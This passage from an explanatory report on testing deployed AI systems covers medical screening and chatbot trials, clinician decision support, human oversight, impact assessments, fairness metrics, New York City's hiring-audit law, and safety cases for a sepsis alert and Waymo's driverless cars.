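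The developers had designed the system to reject poor photographs, which protected its accuracy. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and it rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Staff told the affected patients to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only 10 patients in two hours.

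The usual accuracy figure does not show a clinic how often the model will reject an image. If a model rejects 20% of images and is right on 95% of the rest, only 76 of every 100 patients get a correct answer on the spot. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports that the system it studied was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease among 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme. A commentary in *The Lancet Digital Health*, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022), noted that there were still no validated solutions to the programme's problems with slow internet, cameras and camera operators.

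### A medical chatbot with and without its users

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how much a model's performance depends on the person using it. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one about a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any other source, such as a search engine.

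When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often as the people using the models, and named a relevant condition significantly more often.

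The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they had the whole scenario. Even when a model made a correct suggestion, many users failed to pass it on. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users were little better than chance at picking out the correct ones. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

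Tests without human users did not predict these failures. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about a scenario's conditions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores across scenarios were unrelated to real people's scores.

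The participants only imagined having their symptoms, and the trial took place in 2024 with models that are now old. Newer models may ask better questions and give clearer advice. Repeating the trial with a current model would show whether they do, which higher exam scores would not.

### An assistant for clinicians in Nairobi

Penda's results were better. In early 2025, Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians at 15 clinics access to AI Consult, and Korom and colleagues analysed 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, reviewed the records of a random sample of 5,666 visits. The group with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, which meant about one fewer visit with a treatment error for every 14 visits.

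AI Consult's design avoided both main problems in the chatbot trial. The tool read the record directly, so nobody had to decide what to tell it, and its users were trained clinicians who could judge its suggestions. It also interrupted them only for serious concerns. Even so, the benefit depended on how Penda introduced the tool. During the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then fixed the slow responses, coached its clinicians and told each of them how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

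The results call for caution, partly because OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study, helped analyse it and selected the reviewers. When two reviewers rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only fair. The reviewers also judged care from written records, so the tool could have made care look better than it was by prompting clinicians to write fuller notes. Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients did not respond.

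Agweyu and colleagues tested the effect on patients more rigorously, in a randomised trial at Penda from April to July 2025. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77, which favours the tool, but the 95% interval of 0.55 to 1.08 is also consistent with no effect. Reviewers again rated the records in the AI group more highly. The University of Birmingham's headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, reflects those ratings, although the trial did not show an improvement in its main outcome.

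The two Penda studies are compatible. Judging by the figures from the first, reviewers found treatment errors in more than half of all visits, so a modest improvement was easy to detect. Most of those errors probably did little harm within two weeks, and treatment failure was rare. By the formula for A/B tests, detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.7% would take about 32,000 patients in each group, more than six times as many as the trial had. The trial also added no incentives for clinicians to use the tool. There is good evidence that AI Consult improves records and some evidence that it improves decisions, but its effect on patients' health is still unknown.

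### Whether human oversight catches errors

Providers often reduce risk by having a person review the model's outputs. This helps only if the reviewer can tell good outputs from bad ones. Reviewers accept mistakes when they rely on the system too much and reject good advice when they distrust it. Two participants in the chatbot trial seemed to trust the model because it sounded human, and one wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

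At Penda, ignored advice was the larger problem. In the 2025 trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 of AI Consult's red warnings and rated 918 as safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their choice unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

If the clinicians had ignored good and bad warnings at the same rate of 23.2%, they would have ignored about 10 of the 42 bad ones and about 213 of the 918 good ones. The overall rate of disagreement with the model is therefore a poor measure of the quality of oversight. The tester needs to know how often reviewers reject wrong outputs and how often they reject correct ones.

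A deployer can measure this before release by asking staff to work through realistic cases in which some of the model's outputs are deliberately wrong. The test needs many planted errors, because even with 42, a catch rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The test should also reproduce normal working conditions, because a nurse reviewing one case in a quiet room will probably catch more mistakes than a nurse at the end of a night shift.

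Some planted errors should be omitted warnings, since people tend to relax when a system raises no concern. In the first Penda study, reviewers found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red warning about treatment, but also in 34% of those that ended with a green tick, which a clinician could take as approval.

Having a specialist check every output, as the Thai screening study did with each image, is safer but uses up much of the specialist time the system was meant to save. Agweyu and colleagues also worry that clinicians may lose skills if they rely on such tools for years. Penda's early data suggest that clinicians were instead learning to avoid common mistakes. The share of visits in which AI Consult's first check produced a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the warnings, and did not fall among those who didn't see them. But the study lasted less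 than three months, which is too short to rule out a later loss of skill.

### Whether the institution is ready

Oversight also requires enough qualified people and somewhere to send the patients or pupils the system identifies. In *Beyond Model Readiness*, Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026) propose assessing the institution separately from the model. They work at the AI research centre of the Philippine Department of Education and draw on two projects in a large public school system. The first estimates young children's body measurements from photographs to identify those who may need help. The second analyses recordings of children reading aloud for early signs of learning difficulties. Both models were technically promising, but neither had moved beyond a limited pilot.

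| Area | What the institution needs | What happened in the school projects |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation and operations | Someone with authority to approve or stop the system; trained users; a workable schedule | Approvals and access for more schools took over six extra months, and the school calendar limited when staff could collect data |
| Data | Representative data that it can collect and share | The speech project replaced an earlier idea for which the data did not exist |
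| Human oversight | Qualified reviewers who can overrule the system, and services to refer children to | Reviewers required formal referral routes and limits on who could see a child's risk score |
| Money | A budget for running and retraining the model after the pilot | Reviewers required a plan for continuing the speech project when leaders changed |
| Law | A legal basis, consent and a way to contest results | The photograph project had to settle how units could share health-related data |

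Legara and colleagues do not combine these areas into a single score, because a strength in one may not compensate for a gap in another. An institution with no legal right to share the data must stop, but one that has trained too few staff can still run a small pilot. The possible decisions are not ready, ready for internal validation, ready for a limited pilot, and ready for broader use.

They derived the framework from their own two projects and acknowledge that independent teams in other countries and sectors still need to test it. There is no evidence yet that institutions using it make better decisions. Its questions are still worth asking early, because many of the answers take longer to change than a model does. The photograph project, for example, had an early model within two months, then spent more than six months trying to reach additional schools.

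A deployer can answer some of the questions with arithmetic. At the rates measured at MetroHealth, a sepsis alert set to catch 60% of cases would produce about 50 alerts per 1,000 encounters. A hospital with 200 encounters a day would get about 10 a day. If each takes a nurse 15 minutes to investigate, the hospital would need two and a half hours of nursing time every day, including nights and weekends, and a doctor who can respond when the nurse finds a real case.

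## Assessing effects on the people subject to the system and on society

Workplace tests cover the staff who use a system, but many people it affects never see it. A job applicant may not know that software ranked her résumé, and someone waiting for a benefit payment may not know why it is late. In an impact assessment, an organisation works out how a system could affect these people, records the findings and decides what to change.

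### Working through an assessment

Suppose a benefits office wants a model to flag claims that may be invalid, and plans to stop payment on each flagged claim until an officer has investigated it.

The office starts by listing the people affected. A stopped payment affects claimants and their children, and some people who qualify may stop applying because they fear an accusation. The office will probably miss some effects unless it asks these people, or organisations that represent them, while it can still change the design. The list of responsibilities in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard on impact assessment, also suggests contact with labour representatives (ISO, 2025).

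For each group, the office then asks what could happen and how bad it would be. A correct flag saves public money, but a wrong one delays the claimant's income and lets an investigator look through private records. Severity depends partly on how long an effect lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. The office can repay six weeks of missing benefits, but it cannot easily get a family back into their flat if the delay led to their eviction, so an assessment that lists only "delayed payment" would be incomplete.

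An appeal limits the harm only if claimants can use it in time. If an appeal takes eight weeks and the rent is due in four, the right to appeal will not prevent many evictions. Claimants also need to know that software played a part in the decision, what led to the flag and where to appeal. The official who hears the appeal needs the authority to overrule the system. The office can test all this before launch by having volunteers appeal against mock decisions and measuring how long the process takes.

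The most useful change may be to the office's procedures rather than to the model. If the office keeps paying claimants during investigations, a wrongly flagged claimant has to attend an interview but doesn't lose a month's income. Somebody outside the project team also needs the power to stop the project, because a team that has worked on a system for a year will rarely cancel it. The office should name that person at the start and write down which findings would justify stopping.

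### Three instruments compared

Federal departments in Canada must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights. The European draft on risk management also covers these effects. ISO/IEC 42005 is voluntary guidance for any organisation.

| | Canada's assessment | Article 27 | ISO/IEC 42005 |
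|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | About 97 federal institutions | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance | Any organisation that chooses to |
| Trigger | A system that makes or supports a decision about someone's rights, privileges or interests | First use of a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses, except in critical infrastructure | Criteria that the organisation sets itself |
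| Content | 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation | How, how long and how often the deployer will use the system; affected groups; risks of harm; human oversight; complaints and other responses to harm | The system, its data and setting; affected people; benefits, harms and foreseeable misuse |
| Consequence | A score that determines the safeguards; publication of the results | Notice of the results to a market surveillance authority | Whatever the organisation's own approval process provides |
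| Status | In force, last revised in June 2025 | Due to apply from 2 December 2027 | First edition published in May 2025 |

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers tools that only give an officer a score or a summary, even if the officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It therefore applies to a résumé-screening tool but not to a spam filter. The Canada Revenue Agency, which makes a great many decisions about individuals, is exempt. The government revised the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*, and existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, The Button Newsletter reports.

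Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The answers about risk are worth up to 169 points. A system's share of those points determines which of four impact levels it falls into, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%. The answers about mitigation are worth up to 77 points, and earning at least 80% of them cuts the risk score by 15%.

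A system's level determines who makes the decisions and who must approve the system. In the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, systems at Levels I and II may make decisions without direct human involvement, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The department's most senior official must approve Level III systems, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve Level IV systems. From Level II up, at least one qualified expert must review the system, and the department publishes the review or a summary. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a proposal for the latest revision, kept these rules and added a requirement that a less senior official approve systems at Levels I and II.

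The 15% cut can therefore remove a safeguard. Suppose the benefits office's model gets 90 risk points, or 53%, which is Level III. If it also gets 62 mitigation points, its score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II. The model could then stop payments on its own. Some of the mitigation points may be for privacy measures, which don't help a claimant who loses a month's income.

The weighting is also questionable. Questions about data carry up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for questions about impact. A system with the maximum score for impact and for the type of decision, but no points elsewhere, would get 60 points, or 36%, and end up at Level II. No real system would score zero on everything else, but harmless data can offset a harmful decision. A department that does not know an answer must also select the option with the lowest score, so on questions about risk it benefits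 from not finding out. Publishing the answers is a partial remedy, because outsiders can then dispute them.

The EU AI Act's *Article 27* requires some deployers of high-risk AI systems to assess the effects on people's rights, but the assessment produces no score. The categories of deployer it covers lead to some odd results. For example, a city council that screens job applicants with a high-risk tool must do the assessment, but a supermarket chain that uses the same tool need not. The deployer has to notify the authority but does not need its approval. According to the amended text in *Article 27 fundamental rights impact assessment for high risk AI systems*, the deployer can reuse relevant parts of a data protection assessment to reduce duplicated work.

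The EU's AI Office is developing the template that deployers will have to submit. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) proposes elements for such a template. European standards bodies are preparing a technical report on the subject, according to Portail Qualité. The duty was due to take effect in August 2026, but amendments adopted in June 2026 postponed it, according to Aona's *AI Impact Assessment Template*.

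ISO (2025) describes ISO/IEC 42005 as guidance, so an organisation can follow it and still approve a harmful system. The final draft lets organisations use a short screening to decide which systems need a full assessment. An organisation that assesses only "high-risk" systems should define the term in writing. It should also repeat the assessment before it changes the system's users, data or location. This advice is sensible, but it helps only if the organisation is willing to act on a bad result.

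Canada's instrument is the strongest of the three as written, because it combines publication with safeguards that get stricter as the score rises. But all three leave the assessment to the organisation that wants to use the system.

### Comparing results between groups

Some effects on people can be measured. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives a favourable outcome, such as an interview. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a hiring tool selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. A guideline that US federal agencies adopted in 1978 treats a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as a sign of possible discrimination.

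The ratio is unreliable when there are few applicants. With 20 women and 20 men, the gap of 20 percentage points has a margin of error of about 30 points, so it could easily be chance. With 200 of each, the margin is about 9 points, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. The ratio also doesn't adjust for qualifications. Women might have a lower selection rate because the tool underrates them, because fewer of them had a licence the job requires, or both.

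Other measures compare the system's decisions with the right answers. For the benefits office, the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of valid claims that the model wrongly flags. Positive predictive value (PPV), also called precision, is the share of flags that are correct. The true positive rate (TPR), also called sensitivity, is the share of invalid claims that the model correctly flags. An assessor can calculate each rate separately for every group.

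### Why the measures conflict

These measures usually cannot all be equal across groups. Suppose 30% of the claims from group A and 10% of those from group B are invalid. These shares are called base rates. Suppose also that the model has the same precision and true positive rate for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Invalid claims | 900 | 300 |
| Invalid claims flagged | 630 | 210 |
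| Valid claims flagged | 420 | 140 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| True positive rate | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 420/2,100 = 20% | 140/2,700 = 5.2% |

Someone with a valid claim is nearly four times as likely to be investigated in group A as in group B, although a flag is equally reliable in both groups.

This follows from the definitions. Among N claims with a base rate of p, the model correctly flags TPR × p × N. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, which at 60% precision means two wrong flags for every three correct ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the number of valid claims, (1 − p) × N, gives:

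FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

For group A, this is (0.3/0.7) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.7 = 0.20. For group B, it is (0.1/0.9) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.7 = 0.052. If p differs between the groups, at least one of the other three quantities must differ too, unless the model never flags a valid claim or never catches an invalid one.

The office could set a separate threshold for each group, but this would only replace one difference between the groups with another. Cutting group A's false positive rate to 5.2% while keeping precision at 60% would mean catching only 18% of group A's invalid claims, compared with 70% of group B's. Catching 70% in both groups at that false positive rate would require a precision of 85% in group A, which would take a better model.

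### Which measure should govern

COMPAS, a score that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, led to a well-known dispute about racial bias. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had rated about 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with about 24% of the white ones. The developer, Northpointe, replied that defendants rated higher risk had reoffended at about the same rate in both groups. Both claims can be true because the overall recorded rates of reoffending differed between the groups.

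The argument for equal precision is that a flag should mean the same thing for everyone, because officials treat everyone with the same flag in the same way. If precision were 85% in group A and 60% in group B, the office would be investigating people in group B on weaker grounds. But equal precision doesn't help the 420 people in group A with valid claims, who face a higher risk of investigation than people in group B through no fault of their own. Those who give priority to protecting such people want equal false positive rates. The usual objection is that equalizing these rates can mean ignoring a suspicious claim in group A that the office would investigate in group B.

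Both of these measures depend on correct labels. If the office has investigated group A more thoroughly, its records will contain more of that group's invalid claims, and the difference in base rates may partly reflect the extra investigation. A hiring tool has the same problem if its developer defined a good applicant as someone whom past managers promoted. Selection rates don't require such labels, which is the main argument for using them where past decisions were biased. However, an employer could equalise selection rates by interviewing unsuitable people from one group and rejecting them later.

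The choice of measure should depend on whom an error hurts and how reliable the labels are. The benefits office should give the most weight to the false positive rate, because a wrong flag stops the income of someone entitled to it. A school looking for children who need help with reading should compare true positive rates, because missed cases are the greater concern. In hiring, an impact ratio works best as a warning that prompts the employer to find out why selection rates differ. The benefits office can also make its choice easier by paying claimants during investigations, which reduces the harm from wrong flags in both groups.

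The fairness measure, like the pass mark, should be fixed before testing, because when measures conflict, one of them will usually make the system look fair.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Employers in the city that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios by race and sex, publish the results and notify applicants. The audits do not cover age or disability. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

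For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators searched for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found audits from 18, less than 5%, and notices from 13.

One explanation is that most of the employers do not use such tools; another is that they do but consider themselves exempt. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decision-making, and in practice it applies only where the tool plays the predominant role, as Fisher Phillips' *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes NYC's AI bias audit law* explains. An employer whose managers play the main role in its decisions can therefore properly conclude that it needs no audit. Jacob Metcalf, who co-wrote the study, said employers had "almost unlimited discretion" over whether the law applied to them, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). An earlier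 proposal would have covered most automated hiring tools.

Some employers may also have broken the law by skipping the audit or withholding a bad result. An investigator who finds no audit on a website cannot tell these cases from legitimate exemptions. The 5% is therefore a poor measure of compliance, and it does not measure how fair the tools are.

A later audit makes it more likely that non-compliance is part of the explanation. The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published it in December 2025 after reviewing the city agency that enforces the law. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that his staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches that the agency had missed, while the agency had found only one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement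 "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints. The breaches are only potential, and 32 companies are too few to estimate a citywide rate, but the audit shows that the agency's failure to find more than one breach was not good evidence that employers were complying.

Complaints are a weak basis for enforcing this law, because an applicant who gets no notice may never learn that a tool was used. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists limited proactive enforcement among the Comptroller's findings and reports that the agency has committed to most of his recommendations.

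The narrow scope is probably the larger problem, since better enforcement would not affect exempt employers. Canada's directive avoids this problem by covering any tool that contributes to a decision. A smaller change would require every large employer to publish either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no tool covered by the law, with its reasons. Investigators could then at least distinguish an exemption from a missing audit.

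### Energy, jobs and effects that appear only at scale

Assessments of a single system cover its effects on the environment and the economy less well. The introduction to the published edition of ISO/IEC 42005 (ISO, 2025) lists environmental harm and unwanted workforce cuts among the concerns about AI. Canada's questionnaire includes questions about the sustainability of ecosystems and about economic interests, mainly as effects of the decision that a department is automating. Article 27 concentrates on harm to people and groups, so an assessor could complete the assessment it requires without considering electricity use.

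If the provider supplies the figures, the assessor can easily estimate energy use by multiplying the number of requests by the energy per request, then adding the energy for cooling and a share of the energy for training. If each request uses one watt-hour, a benefits office that runs 200,000 claims a year would use 200 kilowatt-hours, less than a typical European household uses in a month. At the same rate, a service that answers a billion requests a day would use 365 gigawatt-hours a year. The office would reasonably call its use negligible, and so would thousands of other deployers of the same model, but their combined demand might require a new power station. A European standard on evaluating the environmental impact of AI, prEN 18287, was still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité.

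Job losses add up in the same way. If one insurer replaces 50 claims handlers with software, most of them may find similar work at another insurer, but they probably won't if every insurer does the same that year. Each company's assessment would show a loss of 50 jobs in either case.

When many employers use the same hiring tool, the same applicants can be rejected everywhere, and an audit of any one employer would not detect this. Suppose ten employers each select 30% of women and 50% of men for interview, and everyone applies to all ten. If the employers' decisions are independent, a woman's chance of ten rejections is 0.7^10, or 2.8%, and a man's is 0.5^10, or 0.1%. If all ten instead use the same tool with the same settings, and it gives each applicant the same score every time, 70% of the women and 50% of the men get no interview anywhere. The impact ratio at every employer is 0.60 in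 both cases, so ten separate audits would not distinguish between them.

Real employers fall somewhere between these extremes, since they have different vacancies and adjust their tools. Finding out where would require data on the same applicants across several employers, which a single employer could not collect, though a provider or regulator could. The Canadian government has published an early version of a register of its AI systems, based partly on departments' impact assessments. Such a register could show that several departments use the same tool, and someone could then check whether it keeps rejecting the same people.

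## Combining the evidence into a safety case and a release decision

After a team finishes its tests and impact assessment, somebody still has to decide whether to release the system. Separate results don't settle that, even if most of them are passes. The results may come from different versions or settings of the system. For example, a hospital could have a robustness report on one version of a sepsis model, an accuracy report on the next version and a ward trial that used another alert threshold, but no test of the combination that will go live. Small risks that are acceptable individually can also be unacceptable together. Finally, several tests can depend on the same unstated assumption, and if it is wrong, none of them can be trusted.

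Alsayed (2026), who works at an AI assurance firm, argues in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* that many organisations report such results but have no rule for what to do when the results conflict. The paper proposes sorting systems into readiness classes, with set steps for escalating problems. Classes make a decision easier to communicate, but they are only as good as the reasoning behind them, which a safety case puts in writing.

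### A small safety case for a sepsis alert

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a top claim, which the team divides into sub-claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. The team also has to explain why the sub-claims are enough to establish the top claim, and list the assumptions the argument depends on.

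The top claim of a safety case for version 2 of Epic's sepsis model might be that, on adult general wards, missed alerts cause lasting harm in at most one of every 10,000 encounters. In this example, sepsis is as common at the hospital as at MetroHealth, about 18 cases per 1,000 encounters. The sub-claims below use invented figures for the software, staff behaviour and the effects of delay.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
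|---|---|---|
| The model identifies at least 60% of sepsis cases | A silent run on the hospital's own patients | Next year's patients will resemble this year's |
| The software delivers at least 99% of alerts | Load tests and deliberate failures | The live servers have the same settings as the test servers |
| Staff rely on the absence of an alert in at most 5% of missed cases | Observations on the wards after training | Staff behave the same way on every shift |
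| Delay causes lasting harm in at most 20% of those cases | Clinical studies | The hospital's patients are no sicker than those in the studies |

The argument connects them by multiplying probabilities. The model misses 7.2 cases per 1,000 encounters and the software loses another 0.1, so staff get no alert for 7.3. The probability of lasting harm is 0.0073 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.000073, or about 0.7 per 10,000 encounters, which is within the limit.

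Suppose the observers visited only during the day, and that at night, when fewer staff are on the ward, nurses rely on the absence of an alert in 20% of missed cases. If half the missed cases occur at night, the overall average is 12.5% and the rate of lasting harm rises to 1.8 per 10,000, so the top claim is false even though every measurement in the table was accurate.

Safety engineers call a reason like this a defeater. More testing of the model would not have revealed it, but a reviewer who saw "staff behave the same way on every shift" written down could have asked who had checked. A full safety case would need further branches for false alarms, for groups of patients the model serves badly, and for every other serious hazard the team had found.

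### UL 4600 and AMLAS

UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the US safety organisation UL, is a standard for safety cases for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products. It has long lists of topics that a safety case should address, including maintenance, the behaviour of people near the vehicle and what happens when a sensor gets dirty, but it sets no maximum crash rate or minimum number of test miles. The developer has to cover each required topic or justify leaving it out, and someone independent of the design team then assesses the case. The developer must also define measurements that would show that a claim has stopped being true, and track them after release. For the sepsis alert, one such measurement would be the share of missed cases in which a nurse had relied on the absence of an alert, counted separately for nights.

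The lists help with hazards people have already thought of. They are less useful for judging whether a trained model is good enough, because nobody can read a neural network's reasoning the way an engineer reads ordinary code. In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for this part of the argument. The developer first works out what the model contributes to each hazard and turns that into measurable requirements for performance and robustness. In the next stages, the developer justifies the data, the training process, the test results and how engineers built the model into the larger system. Each stage has a template for the argument and a list of the evidence it needs.

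In the data stage of AMLAS, a developer has to argue that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for the safety requirements. If Epic had followed AMLAS for its original sepsis model, it would have had to defend using hospital bills to decide who had sepsis, and a clinician reading that defence could have objected before hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. But under AMLAS, as under UL 4600, the developer sets the pass marks.

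### Waymo's twelve criteria

Driverless cars provide the fullest public example of a safety case in use. Waymo (2023) described a case whose top claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase from industry standards. The claim covers hazards from the vehicle's hardware and software design, from its driving and from the running of the service. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) explains how Waymo has reviewers consider twelve criteria to decide whether a particular release meets that claim.

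| Criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|
| System safety | Analyses of hazards from malfunctions, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, and how many the team has completed |
| Cybersecurity | How hard each known weakness is to exploit, and how serious an attack would be |
| Verification and validation | Test results for each requirement, and the risk from any requirement without a pass |
| Collision avoidance | Performance in conflicts that other road users start, compared with a model of an attentive driver |
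| Predicted collision risk | Predicted crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Predicted rates of improper stops, breakdowns in traffic and slow driving |
| Rules of the road | Scores in set scenarios, and rates of violations on the road or in simulation |
| Vulnerable road users | Notable events involving pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
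| High-severity situations | Coverage of scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, each rated by its worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Unresolved risks above "very low", and whether staff deal with them on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring of cars already in service, and the ability to suspend the service |

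The criteria overlap on purpose because each method misses something. In the collision avoidance tests, the car gains credit in each scenario where it does better than the attentive driver and loses credit where it does worse, and each group of scenarios has a minimum score. If every scenario counted for one point, a release that did better in 30 of 100 scenarios, equally well in 60 and worse in 10 would score +20. If most of those ten involved cyclists, the separate review of vulnerable road users should detect the problem despite the positive score.

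Several criteria measure completed work rather than driving performance. A team can finish every planned hazard analysis and still have planned too few, so these criteria are weaker evidence than crash predictions. But they do prevent a release while a known problem is still unreviewed.

Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation but has not published them in the guidelines. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. That is reasonable for a common standard, but it would not prevent Waymo from publishing its own figures. Without those figures, outsiders can judge whether the criteria are sensible but not whether they are hard to meet.

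### Who decides, and what happens when they disagree

Each method has an owner, who proposes its target and later reports on how the release performed. A steering committee of senior technical and management leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, the top tier, approves the targets beforehand and makes the final decision.

The committee and the board settle conflicts between criteria by judgement, because no formula combines the twelve results and no criterion automatically outranks the others. Favarò and colleagues think residual risk cannot currently be added up into a single total, because the sources of harm are too different. A single failed indicator seldom makes the risk unreasonable, although single events have blocked whole deployments.

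The guidelines rely on discussion to resolve conflicts between people. Owners present their findings on the day of the review, and senior leaders can question the technical experts directly. The guidelines include no vote, veto or right of appeal for an owner who thinks a release is unsafe. A company could record each objection and the board's answer in the safety case, even if it doesn't give every expert a veto. Board members would probably find a written warning harder to dismiss, and investigators would know after a crash whether anyone had given one.

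### Release, restriction, delay or refusal

Waymo's board also decides how to release the software. It can exclude conditions such as denser fog, introduce the software to the fleet gradually, cap the total mileage, and divide that mileage among cities according to how well the company understands each one.

A mileage cap limits the total harm from a mistaken prediction. Suppose the team predicts 0.02 serious-injury crashes per million miles but cannot rule out 0.2. If the higher figure is right, 20 million miles would lead to about four such crashes, while a first month capped at 1 million miles would lead to 0.2 on average. The cap does not change a passenger's risk per mile. It is a good way to handle uncertainty about a risk that is probably acceptable, but it does not justify releasing a car that is probably too dangerous.

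The hospital with the sepsis alert has similar choices. If observers find that night staff rely on the absence of an alert as rarely as day staff do, the hospital can release the system on all the wards in the claim. If they find the 20% figure, it could choose a limited release, with alerts only during the day and a notice at night that the system is off. It could instead attach a condition, such as a routine sepsis check every four hours at night. To enforce that condition, somebody has to count the checks, and the hospital has to decide in advance how many missed ones would lead it to switch the alerts off.

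Delay makes sense when the missing evidence is easy to get, and waiting a few weeks for night observations would do little harm compared with a wrong decision. The hospital should refuse the system if no threshold or procedure meets its pass marks, or if the alerts find too few extra cases to outweigh the harm from interruptions.

Regulators can impose restrictions too. A Waymo filing in California maps and describes the operating area that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved on 21 November 2025. The department had also approved the vehicle model, the Ojai, for use there. When Waymo expanded under an earlier approval that year, it submitted a revised passenger safety plan to the state's utilities commission.

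### How Waymo's crash record compares with human drivers

A release review of a driverless car is a prediction about its safety, and later crash records show whether the prediction was right. The most useful recent check is from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas and years, excluding motorways.

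Driverless car companies had to report even trivial contact, while people often don't report minor crashes. To make the crash counts comparable, the researchers read descriptions of 977 incidents involving several companies' automated vehicles and judged which a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars. The table also includes Waymo's longer record.

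| Comparison | Driverless miles | Outcome | Waymo's rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | About 50 million | Crashes people would probably report | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | About 50 million | Crashes with an injury | 81% lower | 68% to 89% lower |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Crashes with a reported injury | 82% lower | About 79% to 85% lower |
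| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% lower | About 85% to 99% lower |

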